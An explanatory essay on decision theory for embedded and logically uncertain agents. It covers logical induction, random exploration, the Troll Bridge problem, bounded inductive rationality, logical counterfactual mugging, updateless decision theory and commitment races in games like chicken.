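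Garrabrant's result also concerns what the criterion permits, and a typical market might do better. Eisenstat defended looking at the worst case, arguing that the behaviour of these markets is very hard to analyse any other way.

### Occasional random exploration

False beliefs about the ten can survive if the agent never takes it, so the agent could take it occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action to which the market gives a probability below a small number ε, and otherwise compares expected payoffs as before. If ε is 0.01, the agent takes the ten whenever the market gives the five a probability above 99 per cent, and the wealthy trader loses its bet that the ten would yield $0. In the long run, the agent takes the five at most about 1 per cent of the time and averages about $9.95.

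Doubting its hardware does not give an agent the information it would get from trying an action. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. Its credence in going right is above zero, so probabilities conditional on going right are well defined, but they don't help it decide which path is better.

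The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration rounds as a separate kind of case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

An agent that explores will eventually press a button that destroys the world if it has one. Garrabrant thinks a more serious defect is that doing something unexpectedly may have different consequences from doing it as a rule. In his example, the agent gets the bill it takes plus a bonus proportional to the market's credence that it would take the $5 bill. If the maximum bonus is $100, the payoffs are as follows.

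| | Market is 99 per cent sure of the five | Market is 99 per cent sure of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Take the five | 5 + 99 = $104 | 5 + 1 = $6 |
| Take the ten | 10 + 99 = $109 | 10 + 1 = $11 |

An agent that reliably took the five would get $104 nearly every day. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus on a given day is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and in every experiment the ten pays $5 more. The agent therefore settles on the ten and gets $11. It ranks actions by conditional expectations, as under EDT, but it learns from its experiments to choose like a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. A committed two-boxer would accept this result, but anyone who wants the agent to get $104 needs a different method.

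Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example. A candidate for a job as a security guard is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single theft on a random impulse might well be profitable, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But the interviewer would not hire a candidate with a policy of stealing, and a guard couldn't learn this from an impulsive theft that succeeded.

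How much this matters depends on what the predictor can foresee. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that any reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, will learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem because doing so earns more money. This is right if the predictor forecasts each actual choice, including random experiments. But Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. If the predictor knows only how often the agent takes one box, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, so such a learner can't settle on taking one.

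### Troll Bridge

Giving every proved statement a probability of 1 protected the agent from the wealthy trader, but the same rule leads it to choose badly in a case called Troll Bridge. The case grew out of the world in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where one option gave a high reward only if arithmetic was consistent, and Eisenstat worked out the main results.

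An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent normally picks the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. It also follows a version of Nesov's rule, which keeps its conditional credences defined by making it cross if its credence that it will cross is 0. The troll counts this rule as a bad reason, because the agent would be doing something it was certain it wouldn't do.

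The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose my axioms prove that crossing yields −10.
2. My expected utility for crossing is then −10, which is less than the 0 for staying.
3. So if I cross anyway, I must have used the special rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

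The agent doesn't cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode if it did. It would refuse however small the loss, giving up 10 units even to avoid losing a millionth of one. It would also refuse however confident it was at the start that its axioms are consistent. Yet if it had crossed because it expected to do well, the bridge would have held.

An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own consistency, so it seems fair to defend its refusal to cross by saying that crossing would show that something had gone wrong with it, and that an agent in that state had better not cross. But an agent with probabilities ought to be able to weigh a small risk of malfunction against a gain of 10. Similarly, a chess player who considers an odd move should work out how her opponent would reply. She shouldn't reject the move on the grounds that only a mad player would make it, since it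 only looks mad because she hasn't yet considered it.

Experience doesn't fix this problem. In a repeated version, where the troll also punishes random crossings, an exploring agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

People make equally absurd suppositions without harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. She still sees that the $5 is the worse choice. The formal agent makes its absurd supposition about the better option, and rejects that option because of it.

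### Suppositions as matters of judgement

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggests that theorists have put too much effort into finding the one correct way to suppose an action. The probability axioms rule out inconsistent combinations of credences, but they don't determine what credence to give rain tomorrow. Similarly, an agent could judge for itself what would happen if it crossed the bridge, subject to a few constraints.

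The weakest constraint he considers is that if the agent takes an action, the consequences it predicted for that action must actually occur. This constraint is enough for the agent to cross the bridge. A proof that crossing yields −10 forces the agent to lower its conditional expectation for crossing, but the agent can keep a separate estimate of what would happen if it crossed, and act on that.

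Demski thinks this constraint is too weak, because a bookmaker can profit whenever the separate estimate differs from the conditional expectation. In Newcomb's problem with a 95 per cent accurate predictor, suppose an undecided agent has a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. Given that it takes both boxes, the agent expects $51,000, but by CDT's formula taking both is worth $501,000. The bookmaker first pays the agent $52 for a thousandth of whatever it will get if it takes both, which is worth $51 by the conditional expectation. While the agent is considering taking both, the bookmaker sells the thousandth back for $400, which the agent accepts because the causal estimate is now $501. Both deals are void if the agent takes one box, so it either loses $348 or breaks even.

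He therefore wants the two figures to agree in every situation the agent really faces, without the agent calculating one from the other. In Troll Bridge, both could be 10. The agent's argument would then fail at step 3, because a proof from the axioms that crossing yields −10 would force down only the conditional expectation. The agent might still cross because its separate estimate was high, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason. Without step 3, the agent can't complete the proof that crossing yields −10, so the conditional expectation also stays at 10 and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit. A troll could instead punish agents for acting on the separate estimate. Demski replies that it would then be blowing up everyone who doesn't choose by EDT. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross, nobody could get the 10, and staying would not be a mistake.

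He had no way to construct such estimates. The two figures have to agree, and learning may not make them agree. In his example, an agent repeatedly faces a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and $10 or nothing in the large one. One group of traders holds that the contents are fixed, so that taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Another holds that taking one box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. The agent takes one box and gets $10. The first group still dominates the market, so the market's estimate is that taking both would have paid $11. The second group had bet on $1 and probably never gets its money back, although its prediction was correct for every action the agent ever takes.

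So the agent has a problem whichever kind of bet the market uses. If bets on untaken actions are refunded, traders with false beliefs about those actions never lose money, and the agent may keep taking the five forever. If the bets stand, the market settles them by prevailing opinion, and traders with true beliefs may lose all their money. Demski hoped for a kind of bet that is refunded but whose price doesn't respond to proofs like the one in Troll Bridge. Benson-Tilsen had earlier tried to train a market's predictions about possible actions on what the agent actually did, but expected that spurious results would probably remain.

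Demski and Garrabrant had warned that calling these suppositions subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something that lets them choose well, and a theory should explain what that is.

### Hypotheses that recommend and promise

The theory of bounded inductive rationality, from Oesterheld and colleagues, does not use such suppositions. In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick. It evaluates the agent against a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

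The agent has to meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

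Suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1, and an agent always takes the five and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten, and you will get 1" predicts a higher reward in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly the predicted reward. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis more than finitely often, and its estimate must rise to 1. To avoid overestimating, it must then take the ten in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The wealthy trader has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis can only recommend an option and predict its reward, not discourage the agent from taking one.

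The same reasoning works for mathematical bets. In round t the agent may take a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or a payment equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises x, which is exactly what that choice yields. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict the digits, the digit yields 0.5 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and x. To earn that much, the agent must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known payment when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

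Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent takes the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that deliver less than they promise lose their wealth, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again. For example, the i-th hypothesis could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, while the amount paid out per round to all hypotheses shrinks toward zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

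This agent never gives a probability to "the digit is 1". It learns how much reward to expect from the options it takes, which is enough for a long series of bets but not for the researcher who has one year to spend on 3-SAT, because the theory guarantees nothing about any particular round. Testing hypotheses also has the same danger as random exploration. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for pressing the button that destroys the world, an agent whose own estimates are lower must eventually press it.

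In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, provided that doing so reliably pays. Many other theories of learning would instead have the agent minimise regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of what the best available option pays. Oesterheld and colleagues object to minimising regret, using a variant of the problem in which p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4, because never taking option 1 lowers both payoffs to that amount.

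### What such agents do in games

When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each is sure to average at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move whatever the other does. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than that, some pair of agents that meet the criterion will settle arbitrarily close to it. Game theorists call this kind of result, which shows that a wide range of outcomes is possible, a folk theorem.

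In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents can learn to cooperate because mutual cooperation gives each of them 2, while defecting guarantees only 1. Suppose they both cooperate in 95 per cent of rounds and estimate their reward at 1.8. (The payoffs must be divided by 3 to fit the theory's scale, which changes nothing else.) In the remaining rounds, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 1.8, and the other defects. A player who tests the hypothesis that defecting will yield 3 therefore gets 1, and after enough tests can justifiably reject it for ever. Neither player cooperates to influence later rounds, because the theory has each agent pursue only the current reward.

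The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. Agents that defect in 99 per cent of rounds and cooperate in the rest receive an average payoff of 1.01, which also satisfies the criterion. The construction also requires the players to coordinate their tests so that each defects at the right moments.

### What repetition can't teach

A UDT agent has to handle cases in which an action never brings a benefit in the round where the agent takes it. Suppose Omega tosses its coin every day, and count each request for $100 as one decision. The hypothesis "refuse, and you will lose nothing" is correct every time, so an agent that meets the criterion learns to refuse. It then gets nothing on heads, whereas a policy of paying would have averaged $4,950 a toss. Observing more days of both kinds would not give the agent a reason to pay on tails, because paying always lowers its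 reward for that round by $100.

In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy similarly argued that a learner can't discover from experience that Omega's payment depends on what the learner would have done in a situation that didn't arise. She suggested letting the agent commit before the toss. The gains and losses would then both follow from a choice it made, so it could learn that committing is beneficial. Demski worried that an ignorant agent would make foolish commitments early on and be stuck with them. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, and added that she wasn't convinced every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem.

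Commitments help only if the agent gets the chance to make them. UDT was meant to make them unnecessary, but Demski and Garrabrant note that choosing by a fixed prior makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Agents that learn by trial and error rely on what has happened since that prior was fixed. Demski's proposal also does not address counterfactual mugging, and Garrabrant lists the lack of any way to be updateless about computations as a separate obstacle.

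### Two separate problems

More computing power, and the better credences it would allow, would not remove all these difficulties. An agent can lack credences in mathematics without having trouble valuing its options, and the reverse is also possible. The researcher deciding whether to look for a 3-SAT algorithm doesn't know whether one exists, but she could take on either project, and a credence of 4 per cent is enough for her to choose. The agent with a halting oracle could learn whether any sentence was provable, but it still took the five when its search order was unlucky.

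*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion for idealised learners that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about similar agents, so two copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If its initial hypotheses include the truth, its predictions converge to the truth, and play settles close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. But accurate predictions of what happens don't guarantee accurate beliefs about actions that nobody takes, so an agent could be in equilibrium and still be wrong about what would happen if it took the ten-dollar bill.

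*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a version of AIXI that also treats its own actions as data to predict. In a world where every observation copies the last action, the agent never reliably learns this rule from some sequences of actions. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence, and rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 removes the problem in deterministic worlds. Still, a lack of computing power doesn't cause the problem, because the model puts no limit on computing power.

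Logical induction was a large advance in assigning credences to logical statements, but it left open what an agent should expect from an action that its own program rules out. In the Troll Bridge problem, paying closer attention to proofs makes the agent's answer to that question worse.

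## Should an updateless agent act on mathematics it has since worked out?

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) describes a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, finds that it is even and asks the agent for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on an even digit.

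An agent that hasn't computed the digit can value the two policies as it would for a coin toss. If its credence that the digit is even is q, paying when asked is worth 10,000 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, and refusing is worth nothing. With q at 1/2, paying is worth $4,950, and it remains the better policy until q reaches about 99 per cent. Once the agent calculates that the digit is 8, q is 1 and paying is worth −$100. A UDT agent that has seen a coin land still uses the $4,950 value. The case for doing so here is less obvious, because the world in which Omega pays the $10,000 has turned out to be impossible.

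Nesov thought the two cases were essentially the same and that the agent should probably pay in both. He suggested treating the position of the digit as the random element. If Omega picks positions at random, about half of them will have even digits, and an agent that pays on even digits will do well on average. One reader worried that an Omega that already knew the digits could pick an even one every time and collect $100. Nesov ruled this out by stipulating that Omega isn't trying to win.

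### How Omega makes its prediction

Omega has a harder task with a digit of pi than with a coin. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega asks about that digit, it must work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. Running the agent's program doesn't help, because the program will compute the digit and get 5. In Nesov's proposal, Omega instead finds the procedure that computes the digit, replaces its result with "even" and runs the edited program. This involves no contradiction, because the edited program is just a different program.

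A commenter asked what would happen if Omega asked about the number 1 instead of a digit of pi. There seems to be no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, so Omega's verdict would depend on how Omega did the editing. For a large enough prize, an agent would rewrite its own code to suit Omega's method, and no decision procedure would then be safe from revision. Nesov replied that all of the program's information about a remote digit comes from one procedure, which makes it easy to isolate, whereas its information about the number 1 is spread throughout the program. He thought this made the edit for 1 harder but not different in kind. Omega could avoid editing by telling the agent that the digit is even, since what a program does with a given input is an objective matter, but an agent that checks will discover the lie.

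Readers of a later post by Slepnev, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), suggested comparing proofs. If the digit is odd, both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are provable, because their "if" clause is false. Omega could accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. When the agent's code plainly tells it to pay on even digits, the first statement has a short proof from the code, while proving the second requires computing the digit. This method fails if there is a very short proof of the digit's value. Slepnev wondered whether a mathematical fact can replace a coin only when it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

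Editing also gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. An agent that knows Omega's method can't trust its own calculation. When it computes "even", it may be the original agent facing an even digit, or an edited copy that Omega is running because the digit is odd. If the two are equally likely, paying is again worth $4,950. But this reasoning doesn't apply if Omega predicts without running a copy.

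### The argument for a permanent logical prior

Slepnev's post contains the main argument for paying. Suppose an agent can't compute the millionth digit of pi but has to write a program that will face Omega later, with enough computing power to find the digit easily. Any money goes to the agent. The agent only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely, it should accept. It should therefore write a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

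Suppose the agent will itself face Omega after doing more mathematics. If it would refuse then, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. An agent that never wants to rewrite itself in this way must keep using the credences it had before it did the mathematics. Slepnev concluded that consistency over time seems to force an agent to have a logical prior, a fixed assignment of credences to mathematical claims, and to follow it forever.

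He found this startling, because by the time Omega asks, the parity of the digit may be as obvious to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4. He asked whether the agent should really accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that knew from the start that 2 + 2 = 4 would not accept them, because no earlier self was ever willing to bet on the alternative. But the problem does arise for anything the agent once found uncertain. An agent that fixed its logical prior in 2025, with high confidence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, would still make sacrifices for worlds where the hypothesis is true, even after learning that it is false.

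One commenter thought that the agent should refuse, because mathematical discoveries differ from the observations that UDT was designed for. When a UDT agent sees a coin land, it learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but when it proves that a digit is even, it learns about the collection itself, for example that a world it had included doesn't exist. The agent then has reason to value its whole policy differently, and it isn't clear why the earlier valuation should prevail.

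The argument also needs a stronger kind of consistency than the usual one. Philosophers usually call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later fails to follow it. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), a commenter pointed out that "sophisticated" agents avoid this without paying Omega, because they foresee that they will refuse and so never plan to pay. Dai answered that such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could do so before learning the result. Slepnev's argument therefore works against a sophisticated agent only if a good decision theory must never recommend its own replacement, and someone who accepts that requirement is already close to accepting UDT.

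### Using a proof without updating on it

An updateless agent can act on its own proofs when its prior favors a policy of doing so. Suppose it can buy the $40 ticket that pays $100 if a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. Its prior credence that the formula is satisfiable is 0.3, and it expects a solver to settle the matter before the offer closes. Always buying is worth 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −$10, and never buying is worth $0. Buying only if the solver finds a satisfying assignment is worth 0.3 × 60 = $18. The last policy is best by the agent's prior, so the agent runs the solver and acts on the result.

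*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* described updateless agents as scared of learning. Yudkowsky replied that learning just means reacting to information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant unless someone else is perversely punishing it for what it knows. Soto agreed, and said his real concern was how an agent should decide which of its future actions may depend on which information.

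That decision is difficult because the agent has to do mathematics to compare policies. It needs some to see that paying Omega is worth $4,950, and it may need a great deal to value policies in a complicated world. If it does too little, it will choose its policy using poor beliefs, but if it does too much, it may compute the digit, and then paying will look like a loss of $100. The agent can't postpone the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice will depend on everything it has learned.

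The early beliefs can be very poor. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible", because a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. They would like the agent to rely on its later, better beliefs whenever doing so has no downside, and they illustrate this with a version of the mugging that uses a biased coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The agent starts out considering every bias equally likely and sees some practice tosses before the real one.

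Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads, so the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, a policy of paying is worth $100 × 1/12 − $10 × 11/12, an expected loss of about 83 cents, so a UDT agent refuses. Under this rule, it pays only when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases its payment on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice results it might have seen, the agent pays whatever the practice tosses show, as if the coin were fair. The agent should therefore take the practice results into account if and only if Omega does.

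Nobody knows how to get a logical inductor to reason like this about mathematics, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues replace observations with the agent's complete list of credences, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But a sentence that describes such a list is far longer than any sentence the agent has yet assigned a credence to. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for assigning credences to these long sentences. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about what follows from its policy in each case, and Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to provide them.

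### A secret that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents that use logical induction shows what an agent can lose by updating on what it computes. The agent chooses between $5 and $10. It also knows a bit, b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A much more powerful predictor can work out what the agent would do for either value, but doesn't know the value itself. If b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus provided that the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. If the bonus is $100, the four policies have these payoffs:

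| Policy | b is 0 | b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the five | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Five if b is 0, ten if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Ten if b is 0, five if b is 1 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that updates on b always takes the ten. When b is 0, no bonus is available, so the ten is worth $5 more. When b is 1, the agent would like the predictor to expect it to take the five on 0, but it no longer controls what it would have done in that case. So it averages $10 when it could have averaged $57.50. The predictor's forecasts for both values of b are accurate by stipulation, so the loss doesn't come from difficulty in supposing something false.

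Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who sometimes has secrets may do well to be evasive even when they have nothing to hide, and put up with the social consequences, because otherwise their evasiveness would reveal when they have a secret. He says poker is all about this. If a player bets only on strong hands, everyone will fold when she bets, so she has to bet on some weak hands too, even though each of those bets may look like a mistake once she has seen her cards.

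An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior, in which b is still uncertain, and choosing a policy from there. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its early prices aren't considered opinions about everything it will later compute. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an effort to supply one. The effort failed because it made the agent updateless about which logical theory is true rather than about the results of computations, and an agent can be unsure which axioms hold even after it has worked out what a particular program returns.

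### Letting an earlier stage choose

A logical inductor that has run for only a short time is at least ignorant of the right things. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski suggested using it to decide how the agent should respond to the same inductor after it has run for much longer, which he called "a hackish version of logical updatelessness". He developed the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To make its nth decision, the agent goes through three steps:

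1. It runs the inductor up to an early stage f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices at that stage to pick a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor up to stage n and does what the policy says.

If f(1,000) is 10, for example, the agent uses the prices of day 10 to choose its policy, then applies that policy to the prices of day 1,000. In the mugging, it pays whenever the digit is too hard to compute by the early stage. It also takes one box from a predictor it can simulate, provided the predictor is powerful enough to follow the early choice of policy. The agent can still use later proofs, because its policy can refer to the later prices.

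Demski called this a "dirty trick", but said it solved more problems at once than any other he knew. It gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows slowly, the agent will pay Omega even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but it will also spend longer choosing policies based on wild early beliefs. A reader thought mistakes in either direction could be serious, because an agent that ignores too much of its later knowledge may hand control to beings that don't exist, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate. Adding more stages, in which an even earlier inductor decides how to choose the policy, doesn't settle which stage should be the earliest to have any power.

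It can also be hard to keep the early stage ignorant. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent to plant flowers and will run the agent's program only if the agent is sure to plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but never existing would be worse for it. It will choose to plant if it picks its policy before it can tell that it exists, but the early stage will see no reason to plant if the agent's basic data already include its existence.

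The agent also can't reconsider its policy after choosing it, unless the policy happens to allow that. And the method doesn't solve Troll Bridge. A slower f only delays the proof that leads the agent not to cross, because the early stage will eventually find it.

### Revising the prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega comes back every week, forever, and always uses the same digit. If the digit had gone the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. By the agent's prior, each payment still has an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 to benefit a world it had proved impossible before the first payment. Many people who would pay once will start to doubt the policy well before then.

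He also doubts that real agents would have the simple prior that favors paying. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior includes some very odd worlds. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents for having a policy of updating on everything. If the reward is R, refusing Omega is worth 0.5 × R and paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950. An agent on Earth will therefore refuse to pay whenever R is more than $4,950, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth.

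Demski's remedy is to have the agent update late. At time t, it follows UDT using its beliefs from an earlier time, which also moves forward without limit. Such an agent eventually forgets about the lizards and stops paying for the weekly digit. If the delay is long enough, it can still learn to pay when Omega uses a fresh coin each time. Open-minded updatelessness was originally narrower. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the agent would revise its prior only when it became aware of new possibilities or reflected on the principles for choosing a prior.

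Demski has an imaginary critic object that any agent that updates, however late, has an incentive to rewrite itself beforehand so that it won't. The critic adds that UDT departs from what looks best in the moment only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason in the prior need not be a good one. He imagines people who want to give a powerful AI their own prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. The AI can find out which is right, and they would surely want it to use the answer. Real people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

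*UDT1.01*, a series of ten posts that adapts UDT to agents with less computing power, has the agent use different beliefs to judge different effects of an act. The agent uses its current beliefs to judge what the act will cause in the future. It judges effects in branches that didn't happen using the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in. In the mugging, those are its beliefs from just before it computed the digit, and according to them it should pay. These earlier beliefs are usually much better than its original prior. The agent may break the promise if the stakes in its own branch turn out to be far higher than its earlier self expected. The method also includes a correction for cases in which an earlier self expects a later one to misjudge. However, the author did not quite manage to run the method on a logical inductor.

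### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

When he wrote his defence, Demski said he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents avoid rewriting themselves, but he and his colleagues proved some in 2025. The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, for example, but not for being written in C++. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one. Both have the same payoff in a fair environment, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

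The proof is short because the agent has already settled everything it will ever do, so there is no later self for it to trust or distrust. A more realistic theorem covers UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time and doesn't know in advance what it will choose later. It needs five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
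- A self-modification is worth the same as pretending to make it, given that the agent would have responded in the new way anyway.
- The agent expects its own method of choosing to do at least as well as the best pair of responses it could name.
- The agent is certain that the response it will choose to one observation is also the best one to combine with a good response to another.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0.

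The third assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The fourth assumption excludes cases like the red and green buttons, where the agent fails to coordinate with itself.

These theorems support Slepnev's argument for an ideal agent, since they identify conditions under which an agent that chooses by a fixed prior has no reason to change. But they assume a prior that already assigns sensible values to every policy. An agent that is still working out its mathematics doesn't have one, and Demski and colleagues say that a realistic theorem would have to deal with this directly. Until there is such a theorem, Demski's earlier suspicion that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior might rewrite itself by mistake still stands.

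### Racing to commit

The game of chicken shows how choosing early can go wrong when several agents do it. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight will swerve, because 1 is better than −10. So each driver wants to commit first, before learning anything about the other.

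If a driver's credence that the other will swerve is p, going straight is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) and swerving is worth 2p + (1 − p). Going straight is better when p is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Suppose both drivers are initially 95 per cent confident that the other will swerve. By their priors, going straight is worth 2.35 and swerving 1.95, so both commit to going straight, and they crash. More thought might have warned them, but a driver who reasons carefully about the other may conclude that the other has already committed. She then has to give way, just as if she had seen the other commit.

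Dai includes such races in a list of open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He notes that they take place in "logical time", which depends on how much reasoning each agent has done rather than on the clock, and that the obvious ways of being updateless about mathematics don't clearly work. In another of his puzzles, a population of mostly UDT agents meet in random pairs to play one Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing which kind of agent they are facing. With the earlier payoffs and 10 per cent CDT agents, a cooperating UDT agent averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a defecting CDT agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so a CDT agent has no obvious reason to switch to UDT. Dai, who invented UDT, was no longer sure that it was on the right track.

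Kosoy objected that her theory of learning had made progress on all these problems. Her agents begin by demanding the best outcome they can imagine and gradually lower their demands, and very similar agents end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In chicken, though, the agent that lowers its demands more slowly is more likely to get to go straight, so stubbornness is still an advantage. Dai still regarded most of the problems as wide open.

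Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updatelessness doesn't remove the trade-off between using information and being hard to exploit. If an agent lets its action depend on a piece of information, it can respond well to whatever it learns, but others may exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, it is harder to manipulate but may act on a false belief. Which is better depends on the agent's prior, so no rule settles the choice in every case, and agents with different priors may make commitments that clash. Greater intelligence may not help, since a stronger Go player finds it easier to beat a human but not to beat a copy of itself.

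### The case for updating on mathematics

A commenter on Soto's post, "horrified by the mess" that came from being updateless about logic, proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but update on everything they compute. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it doesn't race to commit before thinking. It can still pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss and cooperate in the more common problems that resemble Newcomb's. It loses money if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, but the commenter couldn't see why that would happen often, and an agent that expected it could arrange a commitment beforehand, perhaps by building another agent.

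This proposal keeps some of the benefits of updatelessness. An agent that updates only on its computations can still bluff in poker, because its cards are an observation and it doesn't update on them. It loses money in Garrabrant's problem only if it computes the secret bit. But it does badly against a predictor that it can simulate. It also does badly in Drescher's problem with the transparent boxes if it updates on a proof that links its choice to the digit of pi.

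Soto raised three objections. First, there may be no sharp line between observing and computing, a point he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's screen seems to be doing both. The commenter replied that an agent can count as computation whatever it calculates internally. Second, Soto doubted that other agents would give up the advantages of ignoring what they had computed. Third, an agent that tries to recover those advantages by committing beforehand has to do so before it has thought much, so the commitment may be a bad one.

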